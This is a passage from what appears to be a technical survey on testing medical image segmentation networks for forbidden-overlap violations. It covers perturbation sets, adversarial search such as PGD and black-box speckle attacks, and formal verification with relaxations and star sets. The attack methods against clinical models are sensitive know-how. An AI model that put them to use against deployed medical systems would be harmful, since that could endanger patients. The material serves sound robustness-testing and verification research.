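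**A local patch** represents a small corrupted area, such as a pen mark beside a skin lesion. The set is as easy to state as independent noise if the patch's position is fixed. If the patch can be anywhere, the set is a union of one set per position, and a 5-by-5 patch has 3,600 possible positions in a 64-by-64 slice. Keeping the patch outside C avoids the painted-tumour problem and still tests whether a distant disturbance can change labels in the brainstem. Some tests scatter the altered pixels instead, and one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues list alters anything from a single randomly chosen pixel to all 150,528 input values.

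### Replacing a smooth field with separate limits

VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for the verification tool NNV, describes the bias field as smooth and multiplicative. But its code only multiplies each pixel by a lowest and a highest field value and gives NNV the two results as that pixel's limits, so neighbouring pixels need not have similar field values.

Suppose a coil's field multiplies brightness by a factor that rises evenly from 0.9 to 1.1 across 200 voxels. The factor changes by 0.001 from one voxel to the next, so two adjacent voxels with an original brightness of 0.5 end up 0.0005 apart. If each voxel's factor can instead vary independently between 0.9 and 1.1, one voxel can drop to 0.45 while its neighbour rises to 0.55, a difference 200 times as large. These independent limits also allow a checkerboard of bright and dark voxels, which no coil produces but which would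 strongly activate a convolution that detects edges.

A proof over the larger set also covers every smooth field within the limits, because the set contains them all. It is harder to obtain, since the verifier must also rule out violations on the checkerboard and similar patterns. The constraint may hold for every smooth field and fail only on one of these added patterns.

A counterexample from the larger set of changes needs checking before it is treated as a fault in the network. Dividing its brightness by the original scan's at each nonzero voxel gives the field that would have produced it. If this field jumps between neighbouring voxels, the counterexample is not evidence that the network fails under the brightness variation caused by MRI coils.

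The tutorial treats gamma in the same way, with γ_max giving one limit for each pixel and γ_min the other. Before the full analysis, it runs the network on two images, one made of all the lower limits and one of all the upper limits. For gamma, each of these images corresponds to a single γ, so a failure on either is a gamma counterexample. A failure elsewhere in the set may not be, because it may require different γ values at different pixels.

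NNV could represent the smooth field exactly. Its sets are star sets, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define as all images of the form

c + α_1 v_1 + … + α_m v_m, with Pα ≤ q

Here c is a central image, v_1 to v_m are directions of change, and α is the list of their weights. The matrix P and the vector q set linear limits on the weights. Independent noise needs one direction per voxel, whereas a brightness shift needs only one, an image of all ones. For a bias field, c is the original scan and each direction is the scan multiplied by one term of the polynomial. The linear limits can keep the field between 0.9 and 1.1 at every voxel, which prevents the 96% change at the corner.

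A verifier can still lose the information that voxels change together later in its calculation. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, computes a lowest and a highest value for each number in each layer separately. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that its output bounds for a brightness shift are identical to those for independent noise of the same size, because after the added layer the method records only that each voxel lies within b of its original value. Methods that keep each bound as a formula in the inputs retain more information about how voxels change together. In Henriksen and Lomuscio's experiments, training with such bounds raised certified robustness by up to 31% over training with plain intervals.

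### Brightness shifts compared with noise

If the brightness limit b is no larger than the noise limit ε, every shifted scan also belongs to the noise set. The shift changes each voxel by at most ε, and clipping to the range 0 to 1 cannot increase that change because the original value already lies in that range. A proof for the noise therefore covers the shift, and a counterexample under the shift is also one under the noise.

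A constraint that holds under intensity shifts can still fail under noise. For example, if a network depends only on the difference between two neighbouring voxels, an unclipped shift doesn't affect its output, but noise of up to ε per voxel can change that difference by up to 2ε.

In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam report results that seem to contradict this. Their manuscript is unreviewed and concerns classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. They used 28-by-28-pixel images from two collections, one of chest X-rays with and without pneumonia and one of skin lesions in seven classes. They trained a small fully connected network and a small convolutional network on each collection. Accuracy was about 83% on the X-rays and 69 to 71% on the skin lesions.

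The experiment used 20 correctly classified images for each combination of network, type of change and size of change, which gave 320 problems. In each problem, the goal was to prove that the label stays the same, and two tools were used. Marabou searches for values that satisfy all of the network's equations and give a different label. α,β-CROWN computes bounds on the outputs and splits the problem into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose.

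The convolutional network on X-rays had 23 reported counterexamples under brightness shifts and only 1 under noise, but the shifts were generally larger. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the noise limits were 1 and 3 in some configurations and 3 and 5 in others, while the shift limits were always 5 and 10. A shift of 10 is twice the largest noise limit, so none of the noise sets contain it. The comparison therefore cannot show that shifts are more dangerous than noise of the same size. The counts also combine both tools' runs, so one failing image can count twice.

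DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam do not explain how they encoded the shared shift for the tools. They note that most verification pipelines assume independent limits for each pixel and that linking the pixels is difficult in practice. If their encoding left out the link, the brightness runs were really noise runs with limits of 5 and 10, which would probably produce more counterexamples. Adding a layer whose only input is β would keep the link.

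The comparison between the tools is more informative because both received the same problems. With a limit of 120 seconds per problem, Marabou returned "unknown" on 71 of the 320. α,β-CROWN resolved 68 of these, finding 62 counterexamples and 6 proofs, so most of the properties Marabou left open were false, and it had not found the counterexamples in time. The two tools never contradicted each other.

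The study's text reports 416 proofs, 145 counterexamples and 79 unknowns over all 640 runs, but its cross-tool table implies 406, 160 and 74. The discrepancy makes the exact totals unreliable, though it is too small to reverse the finding that α,β-CROWN decided far more cases than Marabou. A fair test of shifts against noise would give both the same limit, keep the pixels linked in the shift, and count each failing image once.

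## How does falsification search for a violating scan?

A falsifier looks for the scan in a perturbation set S that has the lowest overlap margin. In symbols, its task is to

minimise M(x′) over all x′ in S

Falsification can stop as soon as it reaches a scan x′ with margin M(x′) ≤ 0, which is a counterexample. It can miss a counterexample because a real network's margin has many local minima, and a search that only lowers the margin can end at one where the margin is still positive.

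### Following the gradient

The gradient of M at a given scan contains one number per voxel, the rate at which the margin rises as that voxel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all these numbers in a single backward pass. It requires access to the network's weights, which researchers call "white-box" access.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to use the gradient. For a noise set, in which each voxel may change by up to ε, it works as follows:

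1. Pick a random scan in the set.
2. Run the network and compute M. Stop if M is zero or negative.
3. Compute the gradient of M.
4. Darken every voxel with a positive gradient by a small amount α, and brighten every voxel with a negative gradient by α.
5. Clip each voxel to within ε of its original brightness and to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, start again from another random scan.

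Steps 3 to 5 amount to the formula

x^(t+1) = clip( x^t − α · sign(∇M(x^t)) )

The formula uses only the sign of each gradient value because, if no voxel may change by more than α, changing every voxel by the full α gives the largest drop in the margin predicted by the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε from the original scan, which makes it quicker but weaker.

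A later step can overshoot and raise the margin again, so the search should keep a record of the scan with the lowest margin so far. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) gives pseudocode with a random start and such a record. The search there looks for small changes to raw scanner data that cause a reconstruction network to put a false detail into the MRI image.

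The overlap margin M is the smallest lead in the critical structure C, so its gradient usually comes from just one voxel. The search may keep working on that voxel even if no scan in the set can change its label, and miss another voxel that starts with a larger lead but is easier to change. Running separate searches for several voxels of C reduces this risk but takes more time. The search can also minimise the sum of the leads across C and use M only to check for success.

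The damage an attack does can depend heavily on the quantity it optimises. Wang and Xu (2024), in *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models*, attacked four U-Net-family networks that outline the stomach and bowel on MRI, using one FGSM step with ε = 0.009. The Dice score of one network fell from 0.78 to 0.62 when the step increased the error measure used in training, and to 0.39 when it increased binary cross-entropy, a simpler measure that adds up the error at every pixel. Cross-entropy did more damage to all four networks. More steps might have narrowed the gap, but a search with the wrong objective can make a network look safer than it is.

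### A search with two voxels

Consider a small network whose inputs are the intensities x1 and x2 of two voxels. At the single critical voxel, the target's logit is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), and the only other label has a constant logit c. The margin is

m = c − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Let c = 0.15. The original scan is (0.5, 0.5), and both intensities may vary between 0.4 and 0.6.

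At the original scan, both ReLUs have an input of exactly 0, so m = 0.15. A ReLU has no unique slope at 0, and software usually takes the slope there to be 0. The gradient is then zero, so a search that starts at this point never moves.

The search now starts from (0.55, 0.50), where both ReLUs equal 0.05, so m = 0.05. Raising x1 increases both ReLUs and lowers the margin, while raising x2 leaves the margin unchanged because it increases one ReLU by as much as it decreases the other. One step of 0.05 takes x1 to 0.6, where m = 0.15 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the scan (0.6, 0.5) breaks the constraint.

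PGD also stalls from some random starts. Wherever x1 is smaller than both x2 and 1 − x2, both ReLUs are zero and the margin is flat. This region covers a quarter of the square of allowed intensities. From the other three quarters, PGD reaches the edge x1 = 0.6, where the margin is −0.05 for every x2. The probability that five independent random starts all fail is therefore (1/4)^5, or about 0.1%. This probability can't be calculated for a real network, because nobody knows how much of the perturbation set leads a search to a violation.

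### Attacks with and without the weights

Early attacks on medical segmentation networks showed how much an attacker who knows the weights can control the output. In *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) attacked two U-Nets, one that outlined the optic disc in images of the eye and one that outlined skin lesions. They tried to make each network output a mask taken from a different image in the same dataset, so the target mask had a realistic shape. Averaged over 1,000 attacks, the intersection over union (IoU, the ratio of shared to combined area) between the output and the target mask was 97% for optic discs and 89% for skin lesions.

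The attack worked this well because it took gradients only from pixels that did not yet have the desired label. A version that used all pixels throughout reached only 47% and 43%. Both versions kept the total change small but did not limit the change to each pixel. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, the largest pixel change in an image averaged about 0.17. Many of these images would therefore lie outside a noise set that limits each pixel's change to 0.01, so they could not be counterexamples to a constraint on that set.

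In *Adversarial Heart Attack*, Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues (2021) limited how much each pixel could change. They used PGD with 100 steps to make a U-Net-like network outline the heart in chest X-rays as a heart symbol. With a limit of 2% of the brightness range, the output matched a small heart symbol with an average IoU of 97.8% over 20 test images.

They then repeated the attack without using the network's weights. They trained a second network, called a surrogate, with the same design and 77 of the same 100 training images, computed the noise on it, and added that noise to the original network's input images. The resulting outlines had an IoU of 36.8% with the small symbol, only slightly above the roughly 34% that a correct heart outline already has. Noise meant only to spoil the outlines transferred somewhat better, lowering the average IoU with the true anatomy from 90.3% to 74.7%.

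In one example, Bortsova and colleagues' attack still worked when they confined the noise to the part of the image that could influence the heart's pixels, but it failed when they confined it to a box around the heart. A search that alters only the critical structure could therefore miss violations that depend on its surroundings. They also found it hard to extend an organ's outline into areas that look unlike the organ. When they tried to make the network draw the left lung 1.8 times too large, the IoU with the enlarged target was only 78%, and attempts to extend an outline to the image corners outside the body mostly failed. A tumour label may likewise be harder to force onto healthy brainstem than onto tissue that resembles tumour.

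*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) extended such tests to six networks that process 3D scans. The table gives its results for BTCV, a dataset of 30 abdominal CT scans with 13 outlined organs. Without an attack, the networks' average Dice scores ranged from 73 to 81 out of 100.

| Change to the scan | Mean fall in Dice, using each network's own weights | Mean fall in Dice on five other networks, using a U-Net's weights |
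|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 21.9 | 3.4 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 41.3 | 1.3 |
| VAFA, which alters spatial frequencies | 56.2 | 43.4 |

FGSM and PGD could change each voxel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. PGD fits its noise closely to one network, which makes it stronger on that network but weaker on others. VAFA instead alters how strongly fine and coarse patterns appear in the scan, and those changes transferred well to other networks. An attacker without a network's weights can therefore still attack it by running VAFA on another network. But VAFA searches a different perturbation set. It limits changes to the scan's frequencies rather than to each voxel's brightness, so its scans may lie outside the set that PGD searches. PGD attacks also transfer poorly outside medicine, and *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method to improve the transfer of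 attacks between networks that label street scenes and everyday photographs.

More recent studies have attacked other kinds of medical models. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) reports only a "marginal decrease" in Dice when FGSM and PGD attacked CLIPSeg, a model that accepts text descriptions of what to outline. The model may be robust, or the attacks may have been weak. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), by contrast, changes of size 0.01 made a network miss a target that it had detected in the unaltered CT image. Larger changes also moved its estimate of the target's position further from the true position.

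None of these studies minimised an overlap margin for a critical structure. Most tried to lower the Dice score, which can fall because the network misses the tumour, an error that never violates a forbidden-overlap constraint. The attacks that imposed a chosen mask come closer to searching for a violation, because they made the network put a label where the attacker wanted it.

### Searching a few physical parameters

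A search can vary the parameters of a physical model instead of the individual voxels, so every scan it tries is one the model allows. A brightness shift has one parameter, and a cubic bias field in 2D has sixteen.

If the weights are available, PGD works here too. The derivative of the margin with respect to a brightness shift is the sum of the voxel gradients, as long as no voxel reaches the clipping limits. For a bias-field coefficient, the sum weights each voxel's gradient by the voxel's original brightness and the polynomial term's value at that position. *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* describes a search over the control points of a bias field. The search moves the network's output as far as possible from its output on the unaltered scan, then rescales the field to stay within the limit. This objective requires no expert outline.

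Without the weights, the search can still compute the margin if the software returns logits. For a single parameter, a grid search is enough. Testing brightness shifts from −0.1 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001 takes 201 runs. *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (2022) used a grid with steps of 0.1° to find the rotation that most degraded the output of MRI reconstruction networks. A considerable range of angles caused large drops in quality, so a grid that fine was unlikely to miss them.

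Testing every combination of ten values for each of sixteen coefficients would take 10^16 runs. Random search draws the coefficients at random. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (2019) recommends it as a simple baseline that is often hard to beat. An evolutionary search starts with random settings, keeps those with the lowest margins, and combines and slightly alters them to produce the next batch.

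Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, used an evolutionary search to find sequences of image transformations that make a network mislabel street scenes. The search lowered the network's average IoU to 6.4%, compared with 8.5% for the best gradient attack, and its images were closer to the originals. A search without gradients can therefore do as much damage, but this doesn't show which search method is better because the two attacks searched different sets of images.

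Many clinical products return only the finished mask. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) tested a U-Net under this restriction, with 500 runs allowed per ultrasound clip. One attack strengthened speckle, the grainy noise typical of ultrasound, near the edge of the predicted nodule. The search varied the noise's strength, its distance from the edge and the width of the affected band. Over 31 test nodules, the mean Dice score fell from 0.76 to 0.47, though the fall for a single clip ranged from 0.04 to 0.78. The share of predicted nodule pixels that belonged to the nodule fell from 81% to 58%, so the attack added false regions as well as removing true ones. The largest change to any pixel was about 27% of the brightness range.

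Dietrich and McShannon could measure Dice after every run because radiologists had outlined the nodules. Searching for a forbidden overlap is harder when only the masks are available, because the margin can't be computed from them. The number of target voxels in C can't guide the search, since it stays at zero until the constraint is violated. The search can instead minimize the distance between the target's outline and C.

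The same study shows why a falsifier should attack the complete system a clinic uses. Smoothing the images before segmentation raised the Dice score under the speckle attack from 0.47 to 0.57. But Dietrich and McShannon had created the attack images against the network alone, without the smoothing step. A search that included this step might have found more damaging images.

### Searching generated images

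An image generator turns a short list of numbers z into a scan G(z). A falsifier can vary z to minimise M(G(z)), which lets it explore changes in anatomy or scanner type that have no simple formula. A gradient search needs the weights of both the generator and the segmentation network, while an evolutionary search only needs to run the generator and read the segmentation network's logits.

In *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning*, Chen, Bentley and colleagues (2019) trained a generator to cause errors in a U-Net. For each real CT slice, the generator produced a smooth deformation of the anatomy and a smooth change in brightness. A second network was trained to distinguish the altered slices from real ones, which pushed the generator towards realistic images. The U-Net stayed fixed, but training the generator required access to its weights because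 gradients had to be computed through it.

The dataset covered 150 patients, half of them reserved for testing. At one setting of the attack's strength, the U-Net's Dice score fell from 94.7 to 11.2 for the liver and from 94.7 to 60.1 for the kidneys. At the same setting, deformation alone lowered the liver score to 75.1, and brightness changes alone to 50.1.

These figures need careful interpretation because the deformations move the organs, and the attack's objective did not correct for that movement. It compared the U-Net's mask for the altered slice directly with its mask for the original slice, so it rewarded the generator even when the network correctly segmented an organ in its new position. A search for forbidden overlaps has the same problem unless it deforms C together with the scan or an expert outlines C again.

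Newer generators offer more control over what changes. *RadEdit* (2023) edits medical images with a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) generate versions of an image that look as if they came from another scanner or a patient of the other recorded sex, while largely preserving the anatomy. They use these images to test classifiers, but a falsifier could also search them for violations. An expert still needs to check a counterexample from any generator, because the generator may have produced anatomy that no patient has.

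### Searching compared with fixed degradations

A simpler kind of robustness test applies a fixed list of degradations to every scan. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal, 2026) tested two networks with eight types of degradation, including noise, motion blur and low resolution, at five levels each. The scans were synthetic brain MRIs from a simulator, which are easier to segment than real ones. The better network's Dice score for the whole tumour was 0.990 on clean scans and 0.089 under the strongest noise, which varied more than the scan itself.

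Fixed degradations are useful for comparing networks because every network is tested on the same changes. They also show how typical blur or noise affects the output. But the levels can be too far apart to show where a network begins to fail. In the same experiment, the Dice score fell from 0.986 at the second noise level to 0.486 at the third.

The larger difference is that a fixed test does not use the network's responses to choose the next scan. Malik and colleagues also added random noise to the BTCV scans, and the average Dice score fell by only 0.7 points, compared with 41.3 under PGD. The random noise and the PGD changes may have differed in size, but a network can withstand ordinary noise and still fail under a small pattern tailored to its weights. Stammel and colleagues add that simple brightness and contrast tests can overestimate robustness to new clinics, because they leave out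 realistic variation between scanners and patients.

### When the search finds nothing

A failed search can be weak evidence that no violating scan exists. In the heart-symbol study, the surrogate attack never produced the heart symbol, but the attack that used the network's weights produced it almost perfectly with the same network, test images and noise limit.

Independent random samples do support a numerical statement. Suppose a share p of the samples that a procedure draws would break the constraint. The chance that n independent samples contain no violation is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

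p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 samples without a violation, we can say with 95% confidence that violations make up at most about 1% of what the procedure draws. After 3,000 such samples, the bound is 0.1%. The confidence level means that if violations were more frequent than the bound, a run with none would have had less than a 5% chance.

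In the two-voxel network, violations fill about 14% of the square. Twenty uniform random samples would miss all of them about 5% of the time, which agrees with the bound of 3/20, or 15%.

The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. Suppose each voxel of a million-voxel scan changes independently and uniformly between −ε and ε. The changes nearly cancel out, and their average lies within 0.002ε of zero in more than 999 of 1,000 samples. If the constraint fails only when the scan as a whole brightens by ε/2, this sampling will practically never find the violation. Sampling that shifts all voxels by the same amount could find it in a few runs. The bound is also not a failure rate for patients, whose scans come from a different distribution.

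The successive scans of a PGD or evolutionary search are not independent, so they do not count as n samples, but restarts do if each starting scan is drawn independently from the same random distribution. If 300 such restarts of PGD all fail, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of starting scans would lead this version of PGD to a violation. A better search might still find violations from many of the same starting scans.

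### Two runs before a proof

Proofs take a lot of computation, so it helps to look for an easy counterexample first. In the VeriVITAL tutorial, NNV attempts a proof only if the network passes a check on the original scan and on two endpoint scans, one with every brightness value at its lower limit and the other with every value at its upper limit. The tutorial's code checks a classifier's label. For a forbidden-overlap constraint, it would need to check that the overlap margin is positive on each scan.

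For the two-voxel network, the margin is 0.15 at the lower endpoint (0.4, 0.4) and −0.05 at the upper endpoint (0.6, 0.6). Checking the endpoints therefore finds a violation without a gradient, even though PGD stalls when it starts from the original scan.

If one ReLU is removed from the network, the endpoint check misses a violation. With a margin of 0.15 − ReLU(x1 − x2), both endpoints give 0.15 because x1 = x2 at each. But the scan (0.6, 0.4), which is in the same set, has a margin of −0.05. The endpoints of a noise set darken or brighten every voxel by the same amount, so checking them can't reveal a failure that depends on differences between voxels.

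If the system first subtracts the scan's mean brightness, and clipping hasn't altered the two endpoint scans, both become identical to the original and the check in effect runs the same scan three times. Passing the endpoint check therefore rules out violations only for the scans it ran. The proof must still cover every other scan in the perturbation set.

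## How does a verifier prove that no violating scan exists?

A verifier computes a lower bound on the overlap margin that holds for every scan in the perturbation set. If this bound is positive, no scan in the set violates the constraint. *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2021) applies the same test to attacks on classifiers. The difficulty is finding a valid bound that is high enough to be positive.

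### Three ways to bound two ReLUs

The two-voxel network from the previous section has the margin

m = c − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), with a = x1 + x2 − 1 and b = x1 − x2

Both intensities vary between 0.4 and 0.6. With c = 0.15, the search found a counterexample, but with c = 0.25 or c = 0.35 none exists. If a and b are both positive, the two ReLUs add up to a + b = 2·x1 − 1, which is at most 0.2. If only one of them is positive, it is at most 0.2. The true lowest margin is therefore c − 0.2. A verifier has to establish a positive lower bound on the margin mechanically, using a procedure that also works on networks too large for such an argument.

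**Interval bounds** are the simplest procedure. The lowest value of a is 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2 and the highest is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The range of b is also −0.2 to 0.2. Each ReLU then lies between 0 and 0.2, so

m ≥ c − 0.2 − 0.2 = c − 0.4

This gives a lower bound of −0.05 for c = 0.35 and −0.15 for c = 0.25, so the answer is "unknown" both times. The bound is too low because it is computed as if both ReLUs could reach 0.2 at once, when the first reaches 0.2 only at the scan (0.6, 0.6) and the second only at (0.6, 0.4).

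**A linear relaxation** keeps track of how each ReLU depends on the inputs. Suppose a ReLU's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability* gives three limits on its output y:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u (x − l) / (u − l)

On a graph, the limits enclose a triangle. Its two lower sides are the ReLU itself, and its upper side is the straight line between the ReLU's values at l and u. For l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, the upper limit is y ≤ 0.5x + 0.1. The margin subtracts both ReLUs, so its lower bound uses only their upper limits:

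m ≥ c − (0.5a + 0.1) − (0.5b + 0.1) = c + 0.3 − x1

The x2 terms cancel. The right side is lowest at x1 = 0.6, where it equals c − 0.3. For c = 0.35 the bound is 0.05, which proves the constraint. For c = 0.25 it is −0.05, so the answer is still "unknown".

CROWN, an algorithm Zhang helped develop, applies this idea to deep networks. Zhang points out that in a network without nonlinear operations, all the weights can be multiplied together. CROWN can do nearly the same once straight lines replace the ReLUs. It works back from the output to the input and arrives at one linear formula, such as c + 0.3 − x1, whose lowest value over a noise set is easy to find.

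A negative lower bound doesn't show that a violation exists. For c = 0.25, the relaxed margin is lowest along the edge x1 = 0.6, but the network's actual margin at (0.6, 0.5) is 0.25 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.05. It is still worth running the network where the relaxed margin is lowest, because that point can be a real violation. With c = 0.15, the scan (0.6, 0.5) is the counterexample that the gradient search found.

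### Splitting on the sign of a ReLU input

The verifier settles the case c = 0.25 by **splitting**. A ReLU is linear wherever its input keeps one sign, so the verifier splits the perturbation set according to the sign of *a* and bounds each part separately.

If a ≤ 0, the first ReLU is zero. The second is at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.05 and this part needs no further work. If a ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals a, but the relaxation of the second still allows it to be 0.1 at (0.6, 0.6), where it is really zero. The bound there is 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the verifier also splits this part by the sign of b. That leaves three cases:

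| Case | Margin | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0 | 0.25 − ReLU(b) | 0.05 |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | 0.25 − a − b = 1.25 − 2·x1 | 0.05 |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | 0.25 − a | 0.05 |

Every scan in the set falls into at least one case, so the margin is at least 0.05 everywhere. This equals the true minimum.

The results for the two values of c are:

| Method | c = 0.35 | c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.05, unknown | −0.15, unknown |
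| Linear relaxation | 0.05, proved | −0.05, unknown |
| Relaxation with splitting | not needed | 0.05, proved |
| True lowest margin | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Splitting makes a verifier complete for ReLU networks, because once the sign of every ReLU input is fixed, only linear conditions remain. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this to show that the problem is in NP. A computer can check a guess of the signs in polynomial time by solving a linear program, which means minimising a linear expression under linear conditions. But n undecided ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of signs, so 30 of them can have more than a billion. Good bounds help by closing many combinations at once, as in the example, where the case a ≤ 0 needed no decision about b.

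A verifier can also split the input ranges. Cutting the range of x1 at 0.5 and 0.55 and repeating the linear relaxation on each piece gives lower bounds of about 0.12, 0.07 and 0.01, which also proves the constraint for c = 0.25. Input splitting suits a perturbation set with one brightness shift or sixteen bias-field coefficients. It helps little with independent noise on a million voxels, because halving the range of one voxel barely changes any bound.

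### Star sets

NNV describes perturbation sets as star sets, which it can also propagate through the network layer by layer. As before, a star set contains every image c + α_1 v_1 + … + α_m v_m with Pα ≤ q. The central image c is the anchor, and the directions v_1 to v_m are the generators. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) calls the weights α predicate variables. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts star sets with zonotopes, an older representation in which each weight has its own fixed range. A star set can also constrain several weights jointly, for example by requiring α_1 + α_2 ≤ 1, and the ReLU relaxation depends on such joint constraints.

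For the two-voxel network, the anchor is (0.5, 0.5) and the generators are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), with weights α_1 and α_2 between −1 and 1. The first layer computes a = 0.1α_1 + 0.1α_2 and b = 0.1α_1 − 0.1α_2. Each ReLU adds a new variable, β_1 or β_2, constrained by the triangle's three inequalities. The output is m = c − β_1 − β_2, and a linear program finds that its lowest value under these constraints is c − 0.3. This is the same bound as before because the star set uses the same triangles.

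The star set after the last layer describes a reachable set, which is either the exact set of outputs or a larger set that contains them all. To compute the exact set, the verifier splits the star set in two at each undecided ReLU, so n such ReLUs can produce up to 2^n star sets. VeriVITAL's *Verification Methods* lists this method as sound and complete but slow. The approximate method, NNV's default, uses the triangle instead of splitting and is sound but not complete.

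Tran and colleagues tested exact and approximate methods on VGG19, a large image classifier. They blended a photograph of a bell pepper with 98% of an attack pattern and allowed a tiny variation around that level. The exact method found counterexamples, which the network classified as a strawberry. The approximate method returned "unknown", because a violation in its larger set might not correspond to any real image.

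### Carrying a star set through a U-Net

In *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, Stuart and Duggirala (2025) use three-dimensional arrays as anchors and generators to analyse a U-Net that outlines kidneys. NNV3, the tool that Tumlin and colleagues describe, has a similar extension called VolumeStar, which supports 3D convolution and pooling. The steps are the same in one dimension, so a strip of four voxels is enough to illustrate them.

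Suppose the strip has intensities 5, 4, 1 and 4, and the second voxel may change by up to 2. The star set is

(5, 4, 1, 4) + α (0, 1, 0, 0), with −2 ≤ α ≤ 2

The **convolution** moves a grid with weights −1 and 1 along the strip two voxels at a time, which halves the strip's length. The anchor becomes (4 − 5, 4 − 1) = (−1, 3) and the generator becomes (1, 0). The result is (−1 + α, 3), with the same limits on α. This step is exact, because convolving a weighted sum of images gives the same result as convolving each image and then taking the weighted sum. If the layer also adds a constant, called a bias, the verifier adds it to the anchor only. Average pooling, which shrinks an image by averaging neighbouring voxels, and batch normalisation, which rescales values by constants fixed during training, are exact for the same reason.

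**ReLU.** The second value is always 3, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The first ranges from −3 to 1, so its ReLU is undecided. A new variable β replaces its output, with the limits

β ≥ 0, β ≥ α − 1, β ≤ (α + 2) / 4

The star set is now (β, 3). Its anchor is (0, 3), the generator for β is (1, 0), and the generator for α is (0, 0). The variable α stays because it still limits β. Tran and colleagues work through a ReLU with the same numbers, as do Stuart and Duggirala. In the worst case, a layer with N values adds N variables and 3N limits.

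**Upsampling.** An upsampling convolution multiplies each value by a small grid of weights and writes the products side by side. With weights 1 and 1, it turns (β, 3) into (β, β, 3, 3). This step is linear, so it is also exact.

**Skip connection.** The U-Net now places a copy of the earlier strip, (5, 4 + α, 1, 4), beside the upsampled one. If the next convolution subtracts the upsampled strip from the copy, the second voxel becomes 4 + α − β. The copy and the limits on β share the variable α, so the verifier can derive that β must be 0 when α is −2. The second voxel therefore ranges from 2 to 5, which is the true range.

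The verifier could instead give the copy a new variable γ with the same limits as α. The second voxel is then 4 + γ − β, and γ = −2 can occur together with β = 1. The computed range widens to [1, 6]. This larger set still contains every real output, so a proof based on it is valid, but the extra width can make later ReLUs undecided. If the next layer subtracts 1.5 and applies a ReLU, the computed range of the ReLU's input is entirely positive with the shared variable but includes negative values with γ.

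Stuart and Duggirala describe both options and use renaming to save time. Generators are often all zeros after several ReLU layers, as the one for α is here, and renaming allows these generators to be dropped from the calculation. Some of the voxels they report as undecided may therefore be undecided because of the renaming and not because of the network. Shared variables might decide these voxels without any splitting.

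U-Nets that shrink the image with max pooling need another approximation. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small block, and which value is largest can depend on α. In an example by Tran and colleagues, a block contains 4 + α and 3, with α between −2 and 2. A new variable β represents the maximum and must satisfy β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6. The last limit is loose, since it allows β = 6 even when α is −2 and the true maximum is 3. Stuart and Duggirala removed pooling from their network for simplicity.

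Some medical U-Nets also normalise each intermediate image by its own mean and standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is linear, but the division is nonlinear because the standard deviation changes with the scan. A verifier needs a separate approximation for that division, so a method that handles convolutions and ReLUs may not work on a clinic's network.

### How much the relaxation matters

The triangle is the tightest set of linear limits on one ReLU considered alone, but faster methods use looser shapes. Tran and colleagues compared star sets with two such methods on classifiers of handwritten digits. They selected 100 correctly classified images per network and let every bright pixel take any nearly black value. The table shows how many images each method proved would keep their label under the largest set of changes.

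| Network | Star sets | Polytope method | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 71 | 65 | 0 |
| Medium | 88 | 38 | 0 |

The polytope method, DeepPoly, keeps only one of the triangle's two lower limits. This makes little difference in the small network, but each layer adds to the previous layer's error, so the gap is much larger in the medium network. The comparison favours star sets somewhat, because Tran and colleagues reimplemented both competing methods in their own tool. Still, they ran all three methods on the same networks and images, so the missing proofs come from looser bounds, not less robust networks.

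### Relaxed reachability

The triangle for each ReLU depends on the range of its input. Finding the exact range takes two linear programs, one for the lowest value and one for the highest. Tran and colleagues estimate that, at 0.01 seconds per linear program, finding every range in one layer with 224 × 224 × 32 values would take about ten hours.

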